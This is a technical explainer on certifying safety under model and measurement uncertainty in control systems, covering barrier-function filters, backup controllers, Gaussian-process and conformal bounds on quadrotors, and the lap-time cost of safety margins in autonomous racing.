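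The same paper offers a less demanding way to narrow the uncertainty set. If the system started safe and the filter has certified every action since, the true state cannot be outside the safe region, so the filter can discard any states outside it that are consistent with the measurements. In the example with a reading of 1, this rules out every x between 1 and 1.05. For the remaining states, b is at least 0.2, so u = 0 is safe, and even a filter that treats a and b as independent can certify it.

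### Paying for disturbances that do not come

A filter can also do without a stated error bound. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add two terms to the ordinary condition:

au + b ≥ γ₁|a| + γ₂a².

The engineer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. To see their effect, suppose the actuator delivers u plus an unknown error of size at most d.

1. The error lowers the left side by at most |a|d, so the ordinary condition still has at least γ₁|a| + γ₂a² − |a|d to spare.
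2. If d is at most γ₁, this is never negative, and the original safe region remains safe.
3. If d is larger, the expression can fall to −(d − γ₁)²/4γ₂, but no lower. With α constant, h can then fall to −(d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α).

γ₁ sets how large a disturbance the system can tolerate without leaving the safe region, and γ₂ limits how far it can stray if the disturbance is larger. With all three constants equal to 1, a disturbance of 2 can take h down to −0.25. If γ₂ is raised to 4, h can fall only to about −0.06.

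The filter applies these terms whether or not a disturbance occurs. When a is 1 and both parameters are 2, it holds 4 units in reserve. A disturbance of 2 uses half of that, while one of 0.1 uses a fortieth. The reserve is therefore most excessive when actual disturbances are mild.

In one simulation, a robot had to stay within 1 unit of a corridor's centre line while following a wavy path that swung 2 units each way. The researchers shifted its measurements so that it seemed safer than it was. An ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor with a measurement error of only 0.1. With the same error and both parameters set to 2, h stayed close to 1 throughout, so the robot kept near the centre line and barely followed the path.

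When measurements contain errors, setting the parameters very high can weaken the guarantee. The controller becomes so sensitive that a small change in the measurement causes a large change in the action, and it can tolerate less error. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small values and raising them until robustness and sensitivity are in balance, though actuator limits may stop the increase sooner. They also describe a version in which the extra terms fade as h grows, so that the controller is less cautious when the robot is well inside the safe region.

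### When the filter can certify nothing

Engineers can relax the condition, hand over to a backup controller or restrict the conditions in which the machine operates.

A relaxed filter picks an action that misses the condition by as little as possible. If someone can prove that the shortfall never exceeds s, then h never falls below −s/α, so the guarantee holds for a larger region, much as it does when a disturbance exceeds γ₁. Without such a proof, there is no guarantee. For the boat in a current of 0.4 metres per second, the shortfall has no such limit, because the condition requires a faster retreat the further the boat passes the buoys. The relaxed filter would apply full reverse, but the boat would keep drifting towards the weir.

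A backup controller can preserve the original guarantee if the engineer plans for it. The engineer first finds a small region where a simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests a region around a point where the machine can rest. The boat's backup might be to head for a mooring. The filter then treats a state as safe only if the backup controller can bring the machine from that state to the region without an accident. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) states that this keeps the filter's problem solvable within the actuator's limits even if the original h is not a valid barrier function, because the backup action is always available.

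Measurement error means the filter has only an estimate of where the backup path begins. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) surrounds the predicted path with an envelope that contains the true path, and requires the whole envelope to stay safe and end in the backup region. The filter may occasionally have no solution, although this never happened in the paper's simulations. If it does happen, the backup controller takes over and the safety guarantee still holds.

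The guarantee then depends on a valid bound on the measurement error and on a backup controller that still works with imperfect measurements. It also depends on an accurate model, because van Wijk and colleagues leave disturbances and model error out of this analysis. The filter looks ahead to certify more states, since keeping the machine inside the backup region all the time would be very conservative. But under their general bound the envelope can grow exponentially with the length of the prediction, which reduces performance. If it grows by a factor of e each second, a measurement error of 10 centimetres becomes about 2 metres after three seconds. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024), which deals with disturbances, notes that the envelope can level off if the backup controller brings neighbouring paths together, as a controller that brings a machine to rest often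 does.

Restricting the operating conditions shrinks the uncertainty set, but the guarantee then holds only under those conditions. For the balancing robot, the engineer can calculate whether the motor is strong enough throughout a chosen range of states and disturbance estimates. If it is, a permitted torque exists everywhere in that range, but this doesn't prove that the robot will stay there. The recursive framework does prove that, but only for actuators without limits. The boat's owner could instead certify the boat for currents of up to 0.3 metres per second, which its engine can just overcome, and keep it moored when the river runs faster. The guarantee would then depend on how reliably the owner measures the current.

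## Quadrotor flight: learning the disturbance bound from data

The boat's owner could justify a tighter bound on the current by measuring the river. Similarly, a vehicle can estimate its model error as it moves and recompute what it can safely do. Jaime Fisac, Anayo Akametalu and colleagues gave an early hardware demonstration with quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors) in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*.

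The quadrotor flew indoors, where motion-capture cameras tracked it. An on-board controller handled sideways movement, leaving two state variables, altitude and vertical velocity. A reinforcement-learning program had to learn to make the quadrotor follow a path up and down without touching the floor or the 2.8-metre-high ceiling. The uncertainty set bounded the vertical acceleration that the model's predictions left out.

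### Computing the certified region

Reachability analysis treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. A computer calculates a number V for each point on a grid of altitudes and velocities.

1. V starts as the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer. It is negative beyond them.
2. The computer looks one short time step ahead. It assumes the thrust that leads to the highest V and the permitted disturbance that leads to the lowest.
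3. If the resulting V is lower than the present one, it replaces it.
4. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3 until V stops changing.

V is then the vehicle's smallest distance from the floor or ceiling over time if both players act optimally, and the certified region is the set of states where V is at least zero. The learned controller can apply any thrust while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the thrust from the game's solution replaces it. The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of state variables, so the method suits a problem with only two.

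A larger disturbance bound increases the height a falling quadrotor needs to stop. Suppose full thrust can slow its fall by 5 m/s² in still air, and the disturbance can reduce that deceleration by up to D. Stopping from a speed v then takes a height of v²/(2(5 − D)). From 2 m/s, this is 0.4 metres if D is 0, 0.57 metres if D is 1.5, and 2 metres if D is 4. If D is more than 5, even full thrust cannot hold the vehicle up against the worst disturbance, and the certified region is empty.

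In the first flight, D stayed fixed at 1.5 m/s² and the learning program started untrained, so at first it let the vehicle drop. The safety controller applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. For a while the two controllers alternated near the edge of the certified region. After about 40 seconds the learned controller got the vehicle to climb, and after 60 the vehicle roughly followed a path between 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The vehicle never crashed, but the interventions slowed the learning, because the program learned little about its own commands while the safety controller was overriding them.

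### Narrowing the bound with a Gaussian process

For the second flight, Fisac and colleagues let the vehicle learn the bound. At each moment it subtracted the acceleration the model predicted from the acceleration it measured. These differences were fed to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which values at nearby points are usually similar. It gave a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance at every altitude and velocity. The new bound was the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which should contain the true disturbance with 95 per cent probability.

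The distance over which a measurement narrows the uncertainty interval depends on a length scale, which the researchers refitted to each new batch of data. With the type of Gaussian process they used, one nearly noise-free measurement multiplies the interval's width at a distance of r length scales by √(1 − e^(−r²)). The interval shrinks to 47 per cent of its original width at half a length scale, 80 per cent at one and 99 per cent at two. If the fitted length scale is too long, the bound becomes too narrow at states the vehicle has hardly visited.

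The quadrotor again began with a bound of 1.5 m/s². It collected data for 10 seconds, spent about 2 seconds recomputing the certified region, and switched to the new one. This region was too large because the new bound was based on too little data, which made the guarantee less trustworthy than before the update. The vehicle soon measured disturbances close to the new bound, and the safety controller repeatedly kept it away from the ground. A third region, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the other two in size. The vehicle then followed its path with no further interventions of this kind, and it flew through states that the original bound had ruled out.

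The 95 per cent figure applies to each state separately. If errors at 25 states were independent, the bound would hold at all of them only 28 per cent of the time. The true probability is higher because neighbouring states have similar errors, but it is hard to compute. Fisac and his co-authors report that numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

They did show that the bound need not be right everywhere. Points with equal V form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map. If the bound is correct along just one contour between the vehicle and the edge of the certified region, the safety controller can keep the vehicle inside that contour forever. So a vehicle with a poor model of the air near the floor can stay safe higher up, if it retreats in time.

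### Checking the bound in flight

Recomputing the region takes seconds or longer, so the vehicle also ran a faster check. It kept updating the probability that the disturbance at its current state lay within the current bound, and switched to the safety controller if this probability fell below a threshold. If the bound runs from −1.5 to 1.5 m/s² and the estimated disturbance shifts from 0 to 1.2 m/s² with the same standard deviation, the probability drops from 95 to about 65 per cent. A threshold near 95 per cent would make the safety controller intervene after small changes in the estimate, but it might intervene too late if the threshold were low.

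The check is necessary partly because a Gaussian process with fixed settings has a standard deviation that depends on where the vehicle took measurements, not on what it measured. A surprising reading therefore shifts the interval but does not widen it.

For the third flight, the researchers used a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of 2 m/s², which amply covered its model error in still air. After about 45 seconds they switched on a floor fan that blew at the vehicle from the side. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With it, the vehicle detected the mismatch and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight, which kept it safe but meant it no longer followed the low part of its path. One flight of each kind is too few to show how often the check would succeed. The check also guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at the present moment, not that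 the vehicle will stay safe.

### Fixed bounds and adaptive estimates

Adaptive control can also narrow a bound, by adjusting a few unknown numbers in a model instead of learning a whole function. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) combines this with the barrier condition. If a constant wind could accelerate a drone by up to 2 m/s² but actually accelerates it by 0.5, a filter with a fixed bound allows for 2 throughout the flight, while the adaptive filter uses its current estimate.

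An estimate can be badly wrong just when the drone is close to an obstacle. Kamaldar therefore derives the update rule from a quantity that includes both the safety margin and the estimation error. For one unknown parameter θ with estimate θ̂, it is

E = ln((1 + h)/h) + κT + (θ̂ − θ)²/2Γ,

where h is the barrier function, T measures the distance from the target, and κ and Γ are positive constants. The first term grows without limit as h approaches zero, so a drone that starts inside the safe region cannot reach its edge while E stays finite. The update rule cancels the effect of the unknown error on E. One part of it moves the estimate in the direction that makes h look worse, at a rate proportional to 1/h(1 + h). This factor is 0.5 when h is 1 and about 9 when h is 0.1, so near the edge the filter quickly becomes more cautious.

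Kamaldar proves that the adaptive filter permits every action that the fixed-bound filter permits. In simulations of a car's cruise control, a mobile robot and a drone passing through a narrow gate in a crosswind, the adaptive filter kept all three systems safe and recovered performance lost under the fixed bound. The filter needs a known limit on θ, but only to restrict the range of the estimates, so setting the limit too high does little harm.

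In return, the theory assumes that θ is constant and that its effect follows a known formula. A fan that starts after 45 seconds and has more effect near the floor violates both assumptions unless the engineer has modelled such a fan. The comparison therefore favours adaptation when the engineer knows what kind of error to expect but not its size.

### How far safe exploration can go

A vehicle that learns only inside its certified region needs a better model to certify a larger region, but it needs a larger region to collect the data for that model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask where this cycle ends. Their "feasible zone" is a certified region that lists permitted actions as well as states. Their uncertain model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action.

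The method computes the largest zone that is safe under the present model, tries everything in that zone to learn the true outcomes, and uses them to rule out possibilities elsewhere. It repeats these steps until neither the zone nor the model changes. Along the way, the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. The final zone may still be smaller than the one an engineer with a perfect model could certify.

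Ruling out possibilities elsewhere requires an assumption about continuity. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it changes the model outside it. They use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly outcomes can change. If a tested action leads to an outcome of 0 and L is 1.73, an untested action at a distance of 1 must lead to an outcome between −1.73 and 1.73.

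In one simulation, where the controller accelerates an object along a line, the true constant was 1.73. How much of the largest possible zone the method found depended heavily on the value assumed for this constant.

| Assumed constant L | Share of the largest zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by 10 per cent did not reduce the share, but a 16 per cent overestimate eliminated almost all of it. The drop is probably so sharp because the simulation uses whole numbers. The outcomes at two tested points one step apart can differ by exactly 2 if L is 2, but not if L is 1.9. The share fell less abruptly in a pendulum simulation, from 52 to 9 per cent when the assumed constant rose from 3 to 4. The 52 per cent may understate what exploration could achieve there, because the program uses an approximation when it rules out possibilities.

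When a system's constant is unknown, Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high estimate and lowering it until a reasonable solution appears, but never below the true value. This is risky because finding a reasonable solution doesn't show that the estimate is still high enough. If it is too low, the method can rule out what the system really does. Yang and colleagues also describe estimating the constant from the steepest changes in recorded data, which works only if the recordings include the system's steepest ones.

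They do consider a true system that lies outside the learned set, and argue that it can still be safe. G is zero for a state and action from which the system can stay safe forever according to the model, and larger the sooner a violation could come. The argument requires the most dangerous next state in the model to be at least as dangerous, measured by G, as the true next state. (Their text has "lower" where their formula correctly has "at least".) If an action is certified, even the worst predicted next state has a safe follow-up action. By the condition, the true next state has one too, and the same argument applies at every later step.

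A quadrotor in the middle of a room might meet an updraught stronger than its model allows for and come to no harm, because the model already covers a more dangerous push towards the floor. But to check that the model always covers something at least as dangerous as the truth, an engineer would need to know the true next state for every action, which is the information the model lacks. This condition explains why a wrong model may do no damage, but it can't be used to certify safety.

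An uncertainty set can also consist of theories about the world, and someone must still choose which ones to count as possible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested the effect of this choice in simulated bandits, games in which an agent repeatedly picks among options for a reward and some picks can kill it. Their guardrail considers the theories that remain plausible given the data and blocks an option if the probability of harm is too high under any of them. A parameter sets how many theories count as plausible. Counting more of them reduces deaths but also reduces reward. Suppose an option is harmless under a theory with 99 per cent probability, but has an even chance of killing the agent under another with 1 per cent probability. The average risk is 0.5 per cent, but a guardrail that counts both theories as plausible has to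 treat it as 50 per cent. The mathematical guarantee requires the true theory to be among those considered from the start.

### How many samples a bound needs

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the errors. An engineer collects n past errors and wants a bound that the next error will exceed with probability at most α. The rule is to sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position

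k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. It works if all n + 1 errors, including the next one, are equally likely to have come in any order, a property called exchangeability. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is no larger than the k-th past error with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

If k is greater than n, the list has no such error, and the only bound that the rule can give is infinity. A finite bound therefore requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

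n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A bound with a 5 per cent failure rate needs at least 19 samples, and one with a failure rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999. Measurements taken moments apart are rarely exchangeable, so the engineer may need a separate flight for each sample. At ten minutes each, 999,999 flights would take 19 years of continuous flying, and the bound would be the largest error recorded across all of them.

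Even with enough samples, the promised coverage is an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 19 independent samples, the bound is the largest of them. There is a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent, that all 19 fall below the true 90th percentile, which leaves the bound with less than 90 per cent coverage.

A Gaussian process gives a finite bound for any failure rate from a few seconds of data, because it assumes that extreme errors follow a bell curve. For a failure rate of one in a million, the interval extends 4.89 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 at 95 per cent confidence. The figure of 4.89 depends on the bell-curve assumption, since 20 seconds of flight is too short to measure how often one-in-a-million errors occur. The interval may also be too wide to use. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 1 m/s²,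 the quadrotor in the earlier example needs 0.66 metres to stop from 2 metres per second at 95 per cent confidence. At one in a million it needs 18 metres, but the room is less than 3 metres high.

### Margins that change during operation

Errors from a moving vehicle are not exchangeable, because the controller's actions affect later errors. Online conformal prediction does not assume exchangeability, and it adjusts the bound after each error. If the latest error S exceeded the bound q, which counts as a miss, the bound rises by η(1 − α), where η is a step size. Otherwise it falls by ηα. With α at 5 per cent and η at 0.1, each miss adds 0.095 and each success subtracts 0.005. These changes balance when one error in 20 is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 5 per cent for any sequence of bounded errors.

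*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) adapts this to controllers that plan several steps ahead. The vehicle cannot measure acceleration directly, so the method compares how far the state moved with how far the model predicted it would move, over every part of the last planning period. It keeps several bounds and updates them in turn, because each prediction can be scored only after its period has ended.

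The result limits the disturbance's total effect, but the controller needs a limit on its peak. Cherenson and Panagou therefore assume a known limit L on how fast the disturbance can change. A disturbance that peaks at d must take time to build up or die away, so its total effect is at least d²/(2L). If the total is at most q, the peak is at most √(2Lq). A different formula applies when q is so large that the planning period is too short for the full rise or fall. With L at 2 m/s³ and q at 0.25 m/s, the controller has to allow for a disturbance of up to 1 m/s².

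The test used a simulated quadcopter with a neural-network model and changing wind. The safety result assumes that the controller always has a safe action, whatever margin the method produces. But a run of misses raises the margin, and a large enough margin leaves no permitted action, as in the example of the boat with a weak engine.

A guarantee on the long-run average miss rate also allows misses to cluster. In a 20-minute flight, a 5 per cent miss rate allows one minute of misses, possibly all during the gust when the bound matters most. The average also takes time to settle. With a step size of 0.1 and errors of at most 2, the theory guarantees only that the miss rate after K updates is within 21/K of its target, so guaranteeing a gap of at most one in a million takes 21 million updates.

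In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann seek a guarantee for each step instead. They start with a large margin that is known to be safe and test smaller ones while the vehicle operates. An e-value measures the evidence that a smaller margin is good enough. In one of their examples, the evidence starts at 1, grows by 5 per cent whenever the error stays within the margin and falls by 45 per cent whenever it does not. If the error exceeds the margin at least 10 per cent of the time, the evidence cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The vehicle can therefore check at every step and accept the margin as soon as the evidence reaches 20. That takes 62 successes in a row, and each failure takes another 13 to make up for.

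This method needs no separate calibration data, but it still has the sample-size problem. For a failure rate of one in a million, each success can raise the evidence by at most about one part in a million, so the evidence takes about 3 million steps without a failure to reach 20.

The evidence is also limited to the past, showing that the margin's failure rate was low enough at some moment during the test. To use the margin now, Trakas and colleagues assume a known limit on how much the failure rate can have risen since, given changes in the state, the action and the disturbance. If the limit allows too large a rise, the vehicle returns to the original margin.

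They simulated a robot in a maze 200 times with each method. The table gives results for a permitted failure rate of 30 per cent per step. A breach means the robot approached danger faster than the barrier condition allows, which does not necessarily cause a collision.

| Margin | Average size, relative to the safe margin | Mission time | Steps with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
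| Known safe margin throughout | 1 | 54.4 s | 0% |
| E-values, loose limit on rising risk | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% |
| E-values, tightest limit | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Online conformal (quantile tracking) | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% |

The e-value method and quantile tracking perform almost equally, but their guarantees differ. Quantile tracking exceeded the permitted failure rate at some point in 65.5 per cent of runs, while the e-value versions never did. The two e-value rows use the same statistical test and differ only in how much the researchers assumed about changes in risk. With weak assumptions, the data saved almost no time, so most of the 6 per cent saving came from knowledge of the maze and the disturbance.

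A failure rate of 30 per cent per step also guarantees very little about a whole mission. The paper's bound on the probability of ever leaving the safe region reaches 100 per cent five steps after the robot could first adopt a smaller margin, and guarantees nothing from then on. To keep that probability below 10 per cent over 500 such steps, allowing half of that for mistakes in the test, the permitted failure rate would have to be about one in 10,000 per step. Certifying a margin at that rate takes about 30,000 steps without a failure, far longer than the mission.

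### Conditions missing from the data

All these methods face the objection that data from calm flights reveals little about flight in storms. A Gaussian process partly addresses this because its interval stays wide at speeds and altitudes far from the data, but this works only for conditions that the model includes as inputs. The quadrotor's model had inputs for altitude and velocity but not wind, so it would have used measurements in still air to estimate the disturbance at the same altitude with the fan on. Fisac and his colleagues suggest adding time as an input, so that old measurements gradually count for less. This helps with slow changes but not with sudden ones, such as someone switching on a fan.

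The online check helped because of conditions specific to that experiment. The fan's effect grew stronger towards the floor, so the vehicle met a weaker disturbance first and had clear air above it. Suppose instead that the quadrotor in the earlier example is falling at 2 metres per second and reaches 0.57 metres, the lowest safe height for a disturbance of 1.5 m/s². If a downdraught of 3 m/s² starts at that moment, the vehicle needs 1 metre to stop. Full thrust is already the best response, so detecting the gust cannot prevent the crash, and the vehicle hits the floor at about 1.3 metres per second. To avoid the crash, it would have had to start braking about a tenth of a second earlier, before the gust began.

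Falling back on a safe margin, as in the maze, answers the objection better, because the vehicle uses a smaller margin only while recent data supports it. But the engineer has to know the safe margin in advance, and it has to cover the storm while still leaving the vehicle a permitted action. Flight data from calm weather can't provide that margin. The engineer might get it from wind-tunnel tests or from a rule that grounds the vehicle above a certain wind speed.

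## Racing: the lap time a safety margin costs

Racing makes the effect of a safety margin easy to measure. A car that brakes a little too early loses time at every corner, whereas a quadrotor that stops its descent a little higher than necessary loses almost nothing. The fastest lap uses nearly all of the tyres' grip, so a controller that holds some back to allow for model error laps more slowly. Failures are also easy to count, because the car either stays on the track or leaves it.

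### Planning with predictions that get worse

Many racing controllers use model predictive control, which repeats four steps many times a second.

1. The controller measures the car's position and speed.
2. With the nominal model, it predicts where a sequence of steering, throttle and braking commands would take the car over the next second or two.
3. It searches for the sequence that makes the most progress while keeping every predicted position on the track.
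4. It carries out the first command only, then starts again.

Each predicted position is calculated from the one before, so errors build up. Suppose the track extends 1 unit either side of its centreline. At each step, any existing error grows by a factor of 1.2, and the model adds up to 0.01 of new error. After n steps the error is at most

0.05 × (1.2ⁿ − 1).

Constraint tightening subtracts this bound from the track width at each step of the plan, so if the predicted car stays within the narrowed track, the real car stays within the full track.

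| Steps ahead | Bound without feedback | Half-width left | Bound with feedback | Half-width left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.87 | none | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Without feedback, no plan of 17 steps or more passes the test, even one that follows the centreline. But the real controller will keep measuring the car's position and correcting it. Suppose it steers the car back towards the plan by 0.7 times the error at each step. The growth factor then falls from 1.2 to 0.5, and the error never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02, so the car stays within a band around the plan, which engineers call a tube. The uncertainty set is the same in both calculations, so the first guarantee was vacuous only because the calculation left out feedback. The error was the opposite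 in the two-stage method for scheduling power plants, which gave the operator information it could not have had.

Feedback corrections can be as large as 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, so the plan must leave that much steering unused in each direction. If the model adds 0.02 of error at each step instead of 0.01, this reserve is too small and the error starts growing again. Keeping a reserve slows a race car, because a tyre at the limit of its grip gives no more sideways force when the controller steers harder, and may give less, so the car has to corner below that limit.

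Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, built a tube for a simulated race car at the Yas Marina circuit. Their controller plans 2.4 seconds ahead. In simplified form, the size of the tube, σ, changes at the rate

σ̇ = −ρσ + f,

where ρ measures how quickly feedback brings neighbouring paths together and f is the error that the present manoeuvre can add. Heavily loaded tyres make f larger, so the controller gives up speed mainly in demanding corners. A simpler tube of constant size would hold back grip even at the first step of the plan, where hardly any error has built up. *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026) uses the same kind of tube on tracks whose shape changes how heavily the car presses on the road.

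Bongard and his co-authors assumed that the tyres' peak grip might be wrong by only 2.5 per cent either way, a range they kept narrow so that the controller would not be too cautious. They then tested it outside that range, changing the tyre coefficients by 5 per cent and pushing the car with a force of 200 newtons where the design allowed for 150. The controller with the tube kept the car within its limits, while the nominal controller overestimated the grip and ran wide. When the researchers halved the rear grip along part of a corner, the nominal controller spun the car. The controller with the tube was already driving more slowly, and it recovered.

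These tests show useful robustness, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover them. It holds for a simplified model with straight-line tyre curves, and the researchers estimated how quickly paths converge partly from simulated manoeuvres. The controller may also exceed its track and acceleration limits, at a penalty, when it finds no other solution. Bongard and colleagues report no lap times, so it is unclear how much the extra stability slows the car.

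### Learned models for miniature race cars

An earlier paper, *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017), reports lap times for a simulated miniature car whose true parameters differed from the nominal model by up to 15 per cent. A Gaussian process learned the difference from 350 measurements taken during one lap with the nominal controller. The cautious controller added this correction to its predictions and narrowed the track according to the remaining uncertainty. The results are averages over 200 runs with random disturbances.

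| Controller | Lap time | Track violations (average squared size, in thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 9.55 s | 65.11 |
| True model | 8.76 s | 2.88 |
| Cautious, full learned model | 8.80 s | 0.68 |
| Cautious, faster approximation | 8.90 s | 1.20 |

The nominal controller was both the slowest and the least safe, even though its averages leave out eight runs in which the car lost the track completely. The full learned model takes about 100 milliseconds to choose an action, but the car needs one every 30 milliseconds, so only the faster approximation could run on a real car. The approximation was 7 per cent quicker than the nominal controller and 1.6 per cent slower than the controller with the true model. The 1.6 per cent gap roughly measures how "competitive" it is in the first sense, compared with a controller that knows the real system. It slightly overstates the time lost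 to caution, because the true-model controller gained some of its lead by cutting corners off the track.

Hewing and his colleagues did not test learning or caution alone, so their results cannot separate the two effects. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) offers a hint. In its race-car example, a similar controller cut the average lap by 0.71 seconds, or almost 7 per cent, but improved the best lap by less, which the paper attributes to caution. A safety margin slows a clean lap but saves time when it prevents a collision.

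The controller's probabilistic guarantee is much weaker than its results suggest. Suppose the error in the car's predicted position follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of at most s in any direction. Hewing and colleagues prove that if the prediction stays at least m × s inside the edge of the track, the car is on the track with probability at least

1 − e^(−m²/2).

The simulations use m = 1, which guarantees only a 39 per cent probability of staying on the track at each step. The formula is cautious because it counts large errors in every direction, while a car near one edge is in danger mainly from errors towards that edge. For a nearly straight edge, the true probability is at least about 84 per cent. Guaranteeing 95 per cent by the same formula would require m = 2.45, which would narrow the usable track and presumably slow the car.

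Even the 39 per cent is approximate. The true errors do not follow a bell curve after the first step, and the controller estimates their spread along its previous plan instead of the current one. To reduce conservatism, it narrows the track for only the first 15 of its 30 steps. It can also break the track limit, subject to a penalty. The simulations therefore show that caution and learning together improved both speed and safety, but they do not show how much lap time a formal safety guarantee would add.

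*L4acados* (2024) later applied similar learned models to a 1:24-scale car and a full-size test vehicle. In simulations of the miniature car, the controller drove close to the track limit with the exact model but took the car outside its safety margins with the nominal model.

### Reinforcement learning against optimal control

For several years, the best-known evidence against model-based controllers came from drone racing, in which a quadrotor flies through a series of gates as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with two optimal control methods. The first, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses model predictive control to follow it. The second, contouring control, also follows a planned path but sets the speed along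 it during the flight. The learned policy has no planned path. It was trained in a simulator that randomly varied properties such as drag and thrust, with a reward for progress towards the next gate.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with the nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
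| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when the model was nearly right, but it was useless when the model was wrong. The fastest flight uses all the available thrust all the time, so the drone has none left for corrections. Earlier teams had made trajectory tracking and contouring control reliable on a real drone by slowing them down. Trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit always succeeded and took 6.12 seconds a lap, 14 per cent longer than the learned policy. Contouring control with cautious hand-tuning took 5.8 seconds, 8 per cent longer than the learned policy.

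As with the boiler, the comparison should also count failures. If the learned policy's 85 per cent success rate applies to single laps, the 6.12-second controller is faster on average if each crash adds more than about 5 seconds. A crash that breaks the drone or ends the race is far worse than a 5-second delay. Song and colleagues later flew a learned policy on a more powerful drone for 15 laps without a failure. That is encouraging, but a policy that failed on 18 per cent of laps would still complete 15 in a row about one time in 20.

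To find out why the learned policy did better, the researchers trained a second policy to follow the same precomputed flight as the optimal controller. It followed that flight less accurately than model predictive control did, and both methods failed in the realistic simulator. A third policy, rewarded for progress towards the gates but trained without random variations, passed every gate there. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it pursued a better objective, not because it was a better optimizer. A precomputed flight specifies where the drone should be at each moment, even if a disturbance has made that position unreachable. A policy rewarded for progress can choose a new path, and this one stayed farther from the edges of the gates.

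The laps were slower because planning was separated from tracking and because engineers added margins by hand. None of these controllers had a certificate, so the experiment does not measure how much a certificate would slow a lap. A safety filter does not need a precomputed trajectory, so in principle a policy can pursue the better objective while the filter checks its actions.

*Race to Recovery* (2026) still judges reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to racing and drifting at the limit. It cites a policy that set the first superhuman lap times in the driving simulator Gran Turismo, and Swift, a drone system that beat champion human pilots using only onboard sensors. But model-based methods have also improved. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and colleagues, 2025) presents a predictive controller that improves from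 one lap to the next. On a real drone, it flew laps about 6 per cent faster than the most aggressively tuned version of a leading model-based controller. This means that at least some of the time model-based controllers had been losing was not due to a basic limit of planning with a model.

### Lap times with a safety filter

Predictive control can also work as a safety filter, as in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021). The version used by *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) accepts a command if the car could then brake and steer towards the centreline without leaving a narrowed track. The filter predicts 15 steps ahead and narrows the track by 2 centimetres, about 4 per cent of its half-width. That margin is valid only if the prediction error stays below 2 centimetres for all 15 steps.

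The simplest way to measure how much time a safety filter adds is to race the same controller with and without it. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) tests a barrier-function filter this way on a track the learned controller had not seen. The filter raised the average lap time from 40.4 to 40.6 seconds, or 0.5 per cent, and halved the average number of collisions from 0.4 to 0.2. Those averages come from five recorded laps, so they appear to represent two collisions without the filter and one with it, too few to show that the filter caused the reduction. The remaining collision shows that the filter did not guarantee safety in practice. The fastest controller in the same test took 39.5 seconds and averaged 1.2 collisions.

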